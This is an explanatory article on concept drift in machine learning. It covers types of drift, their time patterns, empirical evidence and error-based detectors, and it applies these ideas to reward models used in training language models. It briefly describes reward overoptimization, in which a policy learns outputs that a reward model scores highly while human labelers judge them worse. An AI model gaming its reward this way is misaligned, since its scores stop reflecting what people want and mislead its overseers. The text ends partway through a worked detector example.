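# Concept drift in machine learning: types, detection, adaptation, and what they mean for learned reward models

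## What concept drift is

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that a trained model's data come from. A model fitted to last year's data has learned last year's patterns, so its predictions can get worse when those patterns change, even if the model stays the same. The problem affects any prediction system that stays in use for long, such as a spam filter, credit scoring model or demand forecast. It also affects reward models, which learn to score human preferences and are used to train language models. For reward models, that training process is a second source of change.

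### Learning from past examples

Most work on drift concerns supervised learning, in which an algorithm builds a model from examples that each pair an input X with its correct answer, the label Y. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a chemical plant. X is the set of sensor readings at 2 p.m. on 2 January, and Y is the true quality of the product at that moment. The engineers have both for past batches, but for a new batch they have only the readings and want to predict the quality.

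Identical readings can go with a good product one day and a bad one the next. What a model can estimate, then, is a conditional probability, P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. A classifier typically answers with the likeliest label. Multiply P(Y|X) by P(X), the probability that this input comes up at all, and the result is the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X)

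An estimate made from old pairs helps with new ones only if the new ones resemble the old. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) states the standard assumption, which is a strong one: every example in training, testing and deployment is drawn independently from a single distribution that stays constant. Under this assumption, a model's accuracy on examples that its developers held back from training is a fair forecast of its accuracy next year, but if the assumption fails, that score describes only how the model did on past data.

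The assumption is hardest to defend for a data stream. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines a stream as a data set whose elements have time stamps. The learner has the elements from before some moment and must cope with the ones after it. A stream may never end and may be far too large to store, so many stream algorithms process each example once and discard it. Gama and colleagues describe the work as a loop in which the model predicts a label for the newest input and the system computes the error once the true label arrives. The system may then use the input and its true label to update the model. In some applications the true label comes very late or never, which delays or prevents both the error calculation and the update.

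### The definition

In this field a "concept" is the joint distribution itself. Concept drift occurs between times t and u when

P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y)

where the subscript marks the time. Webb and colleagues have a small example that makes the inequality concrete. A factory turns out products a and b in equal numbers, and a tenth of each is defective, so an item picked at random is a defective a with probability 0.05. The factory then improves product a and halves its defect rate. The probability of picking a defective a falls to 0.025. The concept has drifted, though the factory still makes as many of a as of b.

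Earlier writers defined a concept as a set of objects, or as a rule that gives each input exactly one label. Webb and colleagues reject these definitions because in many applications the same input needs to have different labels on different occasions. In the factory example, some items of product a have defects and others do not, and the defect rate changed.

Definitions of concept drift vary. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses the term only for a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses it more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution, whether in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, objects that such broad definitions don't identify which component of the data-generating process has changed, which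 someone repairing a model needs to know.

Drift is a property of the data, defined without reference to a model, and it need not make a model less accurate. For example, a classifier in the factory that labels every item sound is right 90% of the time before the improvement and 92.5% afterwards, so its accuracy rises even though the concept has drifted. Conversely, a model can get worse without any drift, for instance because an engineer installed a faulty update. People sometimes say a model is "drifting" when its accuracy falls, which confuses drift with loss of accuracy. Falling accuracy is evidence of drift, but other explanations still need to be ruled out.

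No one can observe P_t directly. Each example in a stream may come from a different distribution, and an observer sees only one draw from each. Estimating the distribution requires pooling examples over a stretch of time, which assumes that little changed during that stretch. Gower-Winter and colleagues illustrate this with a bell curve whose mean gradually increases. If the record is split in the middle, neither half matches the distribution at the start or at the end. They conclude that detecting drift is an ill-posed task, since in practice people can seldom verify that an alarm corresponds to a real change. This is a serious objection to some claims made for detectors, but the definition of drift still holds, although it describes something that can only be inferred indirectly from data.

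### Where the idea came from

Lu and colleagues credit the idea to *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986), which describes STAGGER, a program built to learn categories whose definitions may change. Its recurring example is a fox that recognises rabbits by their colour. The rabbits' coats turn brown in summer and change back in winter, so the fox has to revise its model of prey. Another example is the weather after a volcanic eruption, when signs that used to predict rain may stop doing so. The problem is hard because low pressure and high winds sometimes fail to bring rain even when the concept hasn't changed, so a single failed prediction might be noise or the first sign of drift.

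STAGGER held a set of candidate descriptions, such as "small and red", and gave each two weights computed from running counts. The first weight was how often the description fits positive examples divided by how often it fits negative ones. A description that fits 30% of the positives and 10% of the negatives gets a weight of 3. The second weight was the same ratio for failures to fit, here 70% over 90%, or 7/9. When a compound description's weights worsened past a threshold, the program brought back the simpler pieces it had discarded and resumed its search from there.

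To test it, Schlimmer and Granger changed the target definition twice during a run, from "small and red" to "green or circular" and then to "medium or large". Objects came in three sizes, three colours and three shapes, which makes 27 kinds, and the first two definitions disagree about 16 of them. If all kinds were equally common, a program that had learned the first definition perfectly would misclassify 59% of objects straight after the switch. In the experiment, performance dropped immediately after each change and then recovered. Recovery took considerably longer when the program had received more than four times as much training on each definition.

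The order of the examples matters. If a fox learning the color of rabbits sees all the white ones before all the brown ones, it should learn "white" and later replace it with "brown". If it sees the same rabbits mixed together, it should learn "white or brown". *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) formalizes this by stating that drift exists exactly when data and time are statistically dependent, meaning that an example's date carries some information about the example.

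Ten years after STAGGER, Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996) traced drift to circumstances that affect the right answer but are missing from the inputs. For example, "mild weather" means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa. Another example was a system that learned to recognize when a computer in a cluster was overloaded. The true rule depended on the mix of jobs the machines were running, but the system's inputs included only the lengths of their queues, so the relationship between queue length and overload kept shifting. If the inputs had included the job mix, one fixed rule might have worked throughout. Whether P(Y|X) changes therefore depends partly on what X leaves out. Widmer and Kubat proposed relying only on a window of recent examples and storing old concept descriptions in case an earlier context returned.

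Gama and colleagues wrote their survey to bring together similar methods that researchers had developed independently under different names. Their running example is a classifier that sorts online property news into relevant and irrelevant articles for one reader. While she is looking for an apartment, articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. After she buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the reverse is true. The incoming news and the classifier have not changed, but the classifier is now wrong about both kinds of article.

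### Reward models

A reward model is a supervised predictor of human preference. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, R, that should be higher for responses people like better. The people who supply the training data, usually called labelers, read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one rather than giving each a number.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that researchers still use for the purpose, as in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026). For responses a and b to one prompt,

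P(a beats b) = sigmoid(R(a) − R(b)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts R to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeler's choice. That loss is 0.31 if the model puts the winner one point ahead and 1.31 if it puts the loser one point ahead. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

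*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, for which about 40 contractors labeled data. The reward model's data set had some 33,000 training prompts, and labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Any two labelers agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy even before any drift. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the labelers. The models predicted those labelers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. Accuracy was only slightly lower for the new labelers, but all of them worked on one project, and the experiment didn't test how well a reward model would perform if preferences changed over some years.

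For a reward model, X is a prompt with a pair of responses and Y is the labeler's choice. Their joint distribution can change because people's preferences change or because the model receives different prompts and responses.

The responses change by design. Developers build a reward model in order to train another model, the policy, which writes the responses, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that what it writes scores higher. Left to itself this process could carry the policy a long way from where it began. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for distance from the starting model. The version in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) has the policy maximise

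R(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy, and β a number that sets the strength of the penalty. A response that the policy has become ten times likelier to produce costs 2.3β. Averaged over the responses the policy now writes, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new policy from the old one. In words, it measures how much more probable the new policy's typical responses are under the new policy than they were under the old. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy comes to favour responses that used to be rare.

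The penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* preserves some variety in the policy's output and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, because the model's scores are trustworthy only in that limited region. When the researchers relaxed the penalty far enough, labelers judged the summaries to be getting worse while the reward model predicted improvement, a failure known as overoptimization. The other safeguard is to collect comparisons on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. The InstructGPT researchers noted that this cycle can be repeated indefinitely, although most of their own comparisons came from policies not yet trained with reinforcement learning. According to the literature review in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), reward models remain central to the later stages of language-model training, and newer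 workflows retrain them repeatedly.

A reward model can go out of date, as the news classifier did. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) lists shifts in culture, task requirements and expertise, as well as prolonged interaction with the system itself, as reasons why a population's preferences may move away from a fixed reward model. There is some evidence that individuals' preferences move too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) fitted decision models to people's moral choices in repeated sessions, and the models for one person disagreed slightly more the further apart the sessions were. As the title suggests, it can be hard to tell real change from noise. In all these cases, the questions are how to notice that a learned predictor has gone out of date, how to correct it, and when retraining is worthwhile.

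Suppose the news portal's writers reworked every article until the reader's classifier marked it relevant. Her interests would not have changed, but the classifier would face articles unlike any it had learned from, and its mistakes would determine which of them reached her. A policy in training can change its reward model's inputs in the same way. Methods for handling drift were developed for cases like the foxes, the weather and the reader who buys a house, and it is an open question whether they still work when the predictor's own user causes the change.

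## Which part of the distribution changes, and how fast

When the reader of property news bought a house, the right answers changed but the articles did not. The reverse happened when the portal's writers reworked their articles to suit her classifier. Both count as concept drift, but they need different repairs, so researchers split the joint distribution into factors and ask which one has changed.

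Probability theory offers two ways to split it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The upper line starts with how often inputs occur and then describes how they are labelled, while the lower line starts with the label and describes the inputs that go with it. Both equations hold for any distribution, but *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) ties each to a direction of cause and effect. In fraud detection, a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so X causes Y and the upper line fits better. In diagnosis, a disease causes its symptoms, so Y causes X and the lower line fits better. The direction matters because it suggests which factor can change by itself. For example, an epidemic raises P(Y), the share of patients who have the disease, without changing the symptoms the disease causes.

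Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same (a covariate is an input variable). Prior shift, or label shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the correct answer for the same input changes.

### A spam filter under each kind of change

Take a spam filter that looks for a single word, such as "prize". A tenth of all mail is spam, and the word appears in 80% of spam and 20% of other mail. It therefore appears in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 of all messages, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that a message with the word is spam:

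P(spam|word) = P(spam) · P(word|spam) / P(word) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31

For a message without the word, the probability of spam is 0.02 / 0.74 = 0.03. A filter that blocks only messages that are more likely spam than not will deliver every message, including the 10% that are spam.

Now suppose that the share of messages containing the word rises from 0.26 to 0.6, while the probability that such a message is spam stays at 0.31. This is covariate shift. Delivering everything is still the best policy, but the filter makes more mistakes because more of the mail contains the word, and those messages are more likely to be spam. Spam rises to 0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.03, or about 20% of all mail, and the filter delivers all of it.

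Prior shift occurs if the spammers send more mail without changing how they write, so that spam rises from 0.1 to 0.4 of the total. The word now appears in 0.44 of messages, and P(spam|word) becomes 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.73, which flips the decision to spam. The word is four times as common in spam as in other mail, so seeing it multiplies the odds of spam by four, which raised them from 1:9 to 4:9 before the shift and raises them from 2:3 to 8:3 after it.

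Under real drift, the word's frequency stays at 0.26 but P(spam|word) becomes 0.8, perhaps because spammers start using the word while ordinary correspondents stop. The spam rate among messages without the word does not change. Monitoring the word's frequency would not detect this drift, yet the filter should now block every message that contains the word.

| | Before | Covariate shift | Prior shift | Real drift |
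|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(word) | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| P(spam) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| P(spam given word) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| P(spam given no word) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| P(word given spam) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| P(word given other mail) | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Error of the old filter | 10% | 20% | 40% | 23% |
| Lowest error possible with this word | 10% | 20% | 20% | 7% |

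The last two rows distinguish error caused by a harder task from error caused by an outdated model. Under covariate shift, the error doubles, and no filter based on this word could avoid that increase. Under prior shift and real drift, much of the error comes from using the old rule.

The table also shows why the categories overlap. Covariate shift changed the share of spam, and prior shift changed both the word's frequency and P(spam|word), so it is also real drift. If the word appeared in all spam and no other mail, P(spam|word) would be 1 at any spam rate, and prior shift would not change P(Y|X). Webb and colleagues point out that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does, since P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over the inputs. Prior shift still deserves its own name because a single number describes it. The new spam rate and the old word frequencies within spam and other mail are enough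 to calculate every new probability in the prior shift column.

Gama and colleagues argue that real drift requires adaptation only when it affects the predicted decision. If P(spam|word) rose from 0.31 to 0.45, the filter would still be right to deliver the message. That argument is weaker when the number itself matters, as it does for a reward model, because policy training uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

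### When covariate shift does harm

The filter came through covariate shift with its rule intact because it had P(spam|word) right. The same holds for any model that has P(Y|X) right everywhere, and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof, crediting the original analysis to Shimodaira (2000). Let p_θ(y|x) be a family of models with adjustable parameters θ, and suppose the truth belongs to the family, at θ*. Score each model by its expected loss, the average of −log p_θ(y|x). For any single input x, the loss of θ exceeds the loss of θ* by

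KL( p_θ*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x) ) ≥ 0

which is the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's. So θ* is at least as good as any rival at every input. A change in P(X) only changes how much each input counts in the average, and a model that wins or ties at every input wins under any weighting.

The proof fails if the model family does not contain the true relation, in which case statisticians call the model misspecified. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and an analyst fits a straight line. If the inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6, with an average squared error of 0.006. If the inputs then move to between 1 and 2, the best line is y = 3x − 13/6, which is just as accurate there. The old line predicts 1.83 at x = 2, where the true value is 4, and its average squared error over the new range is 1.34, about 240 times what it was over the old one.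 The relation between x and y has not changed, but the best straight-line approximation to it depends on where the inputs lie. One remedy is importance weighting, which gives old examples more weight when they resemble the new inputs.

An analyst who fits a curve with an x² term avoids this problem but may still have too little data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that when the family is right, ordinary fitting on old data alone has an excess loss under the new inputs of roughly

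Tr( I_T · I_S⁻¹ ) / n

where n is the number of old examples. I_S measures how much an old example reveals about each parameter, and I_T measures how much the predictions for new inputs depend on each parameter. The paper also proves that no algorithm can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. With no shift, the trace is just the number of parameters. For a model with one coefficient, y = θx plus noise, the trace is the average of x² among new inputs divided by its average among old ones. If the new inputs are ten times as large as the old, the analyst needs a hundred times as much data to predict them equally well.

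These results assume that the family is right in the new region as well as the old, and no one can check that without labels from there. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in P(Y|X) is ill-defined where old and new inputs do not overlap. If a word had never appeared in anyone's mail before this year, there is no earlier P(spam|word) to compare with today's, so no one can tell from the data whether its arrival is covariate shift or real drift.

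### Variables nobody recorded

As with Widmer and Kubat's overloaded computers, P(Y|X) can change because of something that X leaves out. The general mechanism takes one line. Let C be a variable that affects the label but is missing from the inputs. Then

P_t(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y|X, c) · P_t(c|X)

The probability of a label given the recorded inputs, P(Y|X), is an average of P(Y|X, C) over the values of C, weighted by how common each value is at time t. P(Y|X) can change even if P(Y|X, C) stays fixed, because the weights change.

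The spam filter's real drift could have come from a change in who sends the messages. Let C indicate whether the sender is a stranger. Among messages with the word, 91% of those from strangers are spam, against 5% of those from people the recipient knows, whose accounts are occasionally hijacked. If strangers send 30% of the messages with the word, P(spam|word) is 0.3 × 0.91 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.31. If their share rises to 87%, it is 0.80. This change is real drift for a filter that records only the word, but only covariate shift for one that also records the sender, which would need no new rule because the spam rate for each kind of sender stays the same.

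This explains some of the disagreement over what is "really" changing. The 91% and the 5% may themselves be averages over something else, such as which criminal group is active. Real drift is a change in P(Y|X) for a particular X, so someone whose X includes more variables may disagree without either person being wrong. One practical response is to look for the missing variable and record it. That only works if the old data varied enough in C to learn from, since a filter could not have learned that strangers send spam if no stranger had ever written.

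### Conflicting names

Authors use the names for these changes inconsistently, so the formula in a paper is a better guide than the term. "Virtual drift" is used least consistently. According to Gama and colleagues, Widmer and Kubat first used it in 1993 for apparent change caused by an incomplete description of the data. Some later authors used it for covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the target concept unchanged, and another used it for a change in the data that moves the decision boundary.

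Moreno-Torres and colleagues define "concept shift" as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays fixed, or, where the label causes the inputs, a change in P(X|Y) while P(Y) stays fixed. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *CaDrift*, use the term for every kind of concept drift and call real drift "distributional shift". *Drift Happens* (2026) applies "label shift" to any change in P(Y), while *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) also requires P(Y|X) to stay fixed. Under the latter definition, every label shift is also a covariate shift, because when P(Y|X) is fixed, P(Y) can change only if P(X) does.

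Some of the disagreement is substantive. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term "covariate shift" only where the inputs cause the label, and "prior shift" only where the label causes the inputs. Webb and colleagues object that in many real tasks some inputs cause the label, some are caused by it, and some share a cause with it. They prefer to define covariate drift as any change in P(X), and to call it "pure" when P(Y|X) stays fixed. Their objection is a good one, because a rule about causes is hard to apply when the causes are mixed.

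Webb and colleagues' other objection, that the 2012 definition of prior shift is too strict, is less convincing. In their factory example, product a's defect rate halves, so its share of all defective items falls from a half to a third. P(X|Y) has therefore changed, which excludes the case from prior shift. But the 2012 scheme already classifies it as concept shift, because P(Y|X) changed while the mix of products did not.

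Even careful authors can mislabel a change. To show how covariate shift can harm a classifier, Moreno-Torres and colleagues represent the inputs of two classes as bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5, then move the right-hand curve to 0.5. The best cut-off moves from 0 to −0.5. An input of −0.25 was more likely to belong to the left class before the move, but is more likely to belong to the right class after it. The example therefore isn't covariate shift under their definition, because P(Y|X) has changed.

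They also set aside cases in which both factors change together, which they considered rarer than the others and impossible to solve. But Gama and colleagues say that all the types may occur at once. In their property-news example, a new editor may change the writing style, a crisis may bring more articles about dwelling houses, and the reader may buy a house, all in the same month.

### Patterns over time

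The same change can happen in different ways. Let A be the old distribution, B the new one, and P_t the distribution at time t. The last column below shows P(spam|word) over eight weeks as it goes from 0.31 to 0.80.

| Pattern | Definition | Eight weeks of P(spam given word) |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | P_t = A before some moment s, and B from then on | 0.31, 0.31, 0.31, 0.31, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
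| Gradual | P_t is either A or B, and the probability f_t of B rises from 0 to 1 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.80, 0.31, 0.80, 0.31, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Incremental | P_t moves in small steps, never back towards A and never away from B | 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.80 |
| Recurring | P_t = A, then B, then A again | 0.31, 0.31, 0.80, 0.80, 0.31, 0.31, 0.80, 0.80 |

Gama and colleagues illustrate sudden change with a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one of a different calibration, and incremental change with a sensor that slowly wears out. Their example of gradual change is a reader whose interest shifts from dwelling houses to holiday homes, but who keeps returning to the old topic for a while. The rabbits' coats, which turn brown every summer, are an example of recurring change. Webb and colleagues give another, a phone app that its owner uses one way at home and another way at work.

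"Gradual" is another name with two meanings. Webb and colleagues use it for any change in small steps and call the alternating kind "probabilistic drift". They write the alternating kind as a mixture:

P_t = (1 − f_t) · A + f_t · B

Alternation and steady movement can be hard to tell apart. When f_t is 0.5, the formula gives a random message with the word a probability of (0.31 + 0.80) / 2 ≈ 0.55 of being spam, the same as incremental drift at its midpoint. If each message independently followed the old or the new pattern, no record of messages could distinguish alternation from steady movement. They can be distinguished when the old concept returns for a whole week at a time, as in the table, or when the intermediate states of a steady change are not mixtures of the old and new concepts. For example, engineers who switch back and forth between an old sensor that reads 0 and a new one that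 reads 10 will never see a 5, but a sensor whose reading moves slowly from 0 to 10 as it wears out will pass through 5.

Some changes are too brief to fit any of the four patterns. An online shop's sales on Cyber Monday, the Monday of discounts after Thanksgiving, differ from those of almost any other day and return to normal by Tuesday. Webb and colleagues call this blip drift, and note that a model that adapts to the blip may lose accuracy if it fails to switch back. A blip counts as drift because it is a run of examples from one temporary distribution, unlike an outlier, which is a single odd example.

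The pattern leaves open how large a change is and how long it takes. Webb and colleagues measure severity, which they call magnitude, as the distance D between the distributions at the start and the end, and duration as the time from start to end. A stock market crash and a recession may end with prices behaving in the same new way, so their severity is equal, but the crash takes days and the recession takes months. For the distance they choose the Hellinger distance, which for label probabilities p and q is

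H(p, q) = √( ½ · Σ_y (√p_y − √q_y)² )

The Hellinger distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. When P(spam|word) rises from 0.31 to 0.80, the distance between the old and new distributions is 0.36.

Severity compares only two moments, so it can miss changes between them. If P(spam|word) goes from 0.31 to 0.80 and back, the severity over the whole period is zero, even though a model trained before the change was wrong for much of the time. Webb and colleagues therefore add path length, the sum of the small distances along the way, which here is about 0.73. They also define scope as the part of the input space where P(Y|X) changes. For instance, a new kind of credit card fraud changes the correct label only for transactions that resemble it. Some authors use "severity" to mean scope, so readers need to check how a paper defines this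 word too.

Most of these definitions assume stable periods between changes. A jump from A to B makes sense only if A and B each last for a while. Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, argue that in some applications drift is continual. A detector that reports only whether drift has occurred is of limited use there, because drift is always occurring. They propose mapping how much each variable drifts over time, alone and together with others.

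### Which kinds occur in real data

The best evidence on whether P(X) or P(Y|X) changes comes from tabular data about people and traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on data from one place, tested them on data from another, and estimated how much of the lost accuracy came from changes in P(X) and how much from changes in P(Y|X). They used five data sets, three from US census surveys and two from traffic records, and tested 22 learning algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations.

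A method called DISDE divided the loss between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X). It first finds inputs that are common in both places by weighting each input x in proportion to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are its densities in the old and new data. The weight is large only if both densities are. On these shared inputs, any difference in a model's performance between the two places must come from P(Y|X), and the method attributes the remaining loss to P(X). The results for seven comparisons follow.

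| Data | Trained on → tested on | Accuracy lost, in points | Share due to P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
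| Income, with an artificial age shift | Mostly young → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of places in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. Changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs, and for over 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper's introduction instead gives 80% as the share of pairs in which the loss was mainly due to P(Y|X). They revised and retitled the paper in 2024, this time with 60,000 configurations. They again found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most prevalent, and contrasted this with the heavy focus on covariate shift in machine learning research.

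The type of shift affected how well performance on the old data predicted performance on the new, as well as the size of the loss. In the artificial age shift, models that did better on the old data also tended to do better on the new (R² = 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). From California to Puerto Rico, the relation was weak (R² = 0.19). Picking the model with the best score on old data is therefore reasonable under covariate shift but closer to a guess under real drift.

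Liu and colleagues kept only pairs with a loss above eight points, which excluded any covariate shift that the models handled well, so the 87.2% is not an estimate of how often P(Y|X) changes in general. Nearly all of the comparisons are also between places. The one natural comparison across time, from 2010 to 2017, is the only one in the table that is drift in the strict sense. There, P(Y|X) accounted for only 13% of the loss and P(X) for the rest. A single comparison is limited evidence, but it does not support the idea that real drift dominates over time.

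Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on a larger scale in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. For each of three census tasks, they paired each of 51 US states and territories with the other 50, giving 7,650 pairs with 20,000 examples from each side. They again found that the losses came mainly from changes in P(Y|X), but every pair compared different places rather than different times.

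Both papers name missing variables as the cause. A census form doesn't record everything that determines a person's income, and the local economy differs between California and Puerto Rico. This is a plausible conjecture, and it fits a finding by Liu and colleagues that the two places differed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs. Zeng and colleagues came closest to testing it when they gave their models a Wikipedia description of each state's economy, which sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. But a model trained on one state sees the same description for every person, so it can't learn what the description implies, and the mixed result is weak evidence either way.

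Liu and colleagues expect less real drift in image and language tasks, where the pixels or words usually contain most of what determines the label. That argument fits preference data poorly. A reward model's input includes the full text of both responses but usually not the labeler's identity, and InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed with each other. Some of that disagreement is surely noise, but to the extent that it reflects differences between people, hiring different labelers can change P(Y|X) even if no individual changes their mind.

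Longer records exist, but they seldom separate the factors. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* used data from an online learning platform, covering the five school years from 2019–2020 to 2023–2024, to predict whether students would answer the next exercise correctly. The researchers trained models on each year and tested them on that year and later ones. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Over four years, AUC fell by about 0.03 for the most stable model, which had some 2,000 parameters, and by about 0.17 for the least stable, which had over 12 million. The share of correct answers also fell, from 72.8% to 66.0%, so P(Y) changed. The study did not measure how much of the loss in AUC came from new kinds of students and exercises and how much from a changed relation between past and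 future answers. All the models faced the same data, so the gap between the two losses is due to differences between the models, not differences in drift.

There is less evidence on the time patterns. Gama and colleagues write that many adaptive methods assume sudden changes that never recur, although mixtures of several patterns are common in practice. They give no counts. Barboza and colleagues note that researchers usually study drift with synthetic generators, including STAGGER's from 1986. In these experiments the researcher chooses when and how abruptly the concept changes, so the results can show how well a method handles each pattern but not how often that pattern occurs in practice.

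## Detecting drift from a model's errors

When true labels arrive soon after the predictions, a model's mistakes are the most direct evidence of drift. Let e_t be 1 if the model gets example t wrong and 0 if it gets it right. While the model and the distribution both stay the same, this sequence behaves like flips of a biased coin, with the model's error rate as the probability of a 1. Drift that harms the model raises this rate. An error-based drift detector is a rule for deciding when recent errors no longer fit the old rate.

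This approach reduces each example to a single bit, so it works with any classifier. It also avoids needless retraining by ignoring changes that don't reduce the model's accuracy. But it can't detect a change that leaves the error rate the same. Most of these rules also detect only increases in the error rate, so they would have missed the drift in the factory example, where accuracy improved. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* proves that drift can leave the error rate unchanged while altering how uncertain the model's predictions are, and proposes monitoring that uncertainty instead.

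In the worked examples below, a classifier errs on 10% of examples during a stable period, and then its error rate jumps to 20%. The detection delays assume that mistakes occur at exactly their average rate, but real delays vary widely around these values.

### Adding up deviations: CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

The oldest of these methods, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, goes back to work by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954. In the form that Gama and colleagues give in their survey, it keeps one running total:

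g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + x_t − δ), with an alarm when g_t > λ

Here x_t is the amount by which the latest value exceeds what the user expected, in this scenario e_t − 0.10. The slack δ is how large a change the user will tolerate, and λ is the threshold. If δ is 0.05, each mistake adds 0.85 to the total and each correct answer subtracts 0.15. At 10% error the total loses 0.05 per example on average and stays near zero. At 20% it gains 0.05 per example, so it reaches a threshold of 10 in about 200 examples. Because the total never goes below zero, it never has to rise by more than λ to reach the threshold, however long the model predicted well beforehand.

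CUSUM's weakness is that its user must choose the expected error rate, the slack δ and the alarm threshold λ in advance. If the error rate rises from 10% to 14% and δ is larger than that increase, the running total still tends to fall, and any alarm is due to chance.

The Page-Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM, estimates the expected error rate from the stream. Let ē_t be the average of all the errors up to time t. The test adds up the deviations from this average and compares the sum with its lowest value so far:

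m_T = Σ_{t≤T} (e_t − ē_t − δ), with an alarm when m_T − min_{t≤T} m_t > λ

(The survey prints the final average, ē_T, in every term. The deviations would then always cancel, so the average has to be the one that held at each step.)

Estimating the baseline creates a different problem because errors made after the drift gradually raise the estimate. Suppose the error rate jumps to 20% after 1,000 examples at the original rate. After another 1,000 examples, the running average has reached 15%. The new error rate exceeds it by only δ, so the statistic stops growing. It peaks at about 19 on average, so a user who set λ much higher may never get an alarm.

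### Control charts: DDM and EDDM

Factories use control charts to track a defect rate and stop the line when it goes above a limit. In 2004 Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, applied the idea to a classifier's mistakes. Their Drift Detection Method, DDM, computes the error rate p_i over the first i examples and its standard deviation:

s_i = √( p_i(1 − p_i) / i )

The method records the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. It then has two alarm lines:

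- warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2·s_min
- drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) monitors a model's error rate as labelled examples arrive. If the examples come from a fixed distribution, the error rate should fall or level off as the model learns, so a significant rise suggests that the distribution has changed. After i examples, DDM computes the error rate p_i and its standard deviation s_i, and it stores their values as p_min and s_min whenever p_i + s_i reaches a new low. It issues a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift when the sum reaches p_min + 3s_min. Because the sum includes s_i, the error rate itself has to rise by only about two standard deviations for DDM to declare drift. DDM then trains a new model on the examples that have arrived since the warning. If the sum falls back below the warning level first, DDM treats the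 warning as a false alarm.

After 1,000 examples at 10% error, s_min is √(0.09/1000) = 0.0095, and the drift line is at 0.1 + 3 × 0.0095 = 0.128. Then the error rate jumps to 20%. After k more examples the overall rate is

p = (100 + 0.2k) / (1000 + k)

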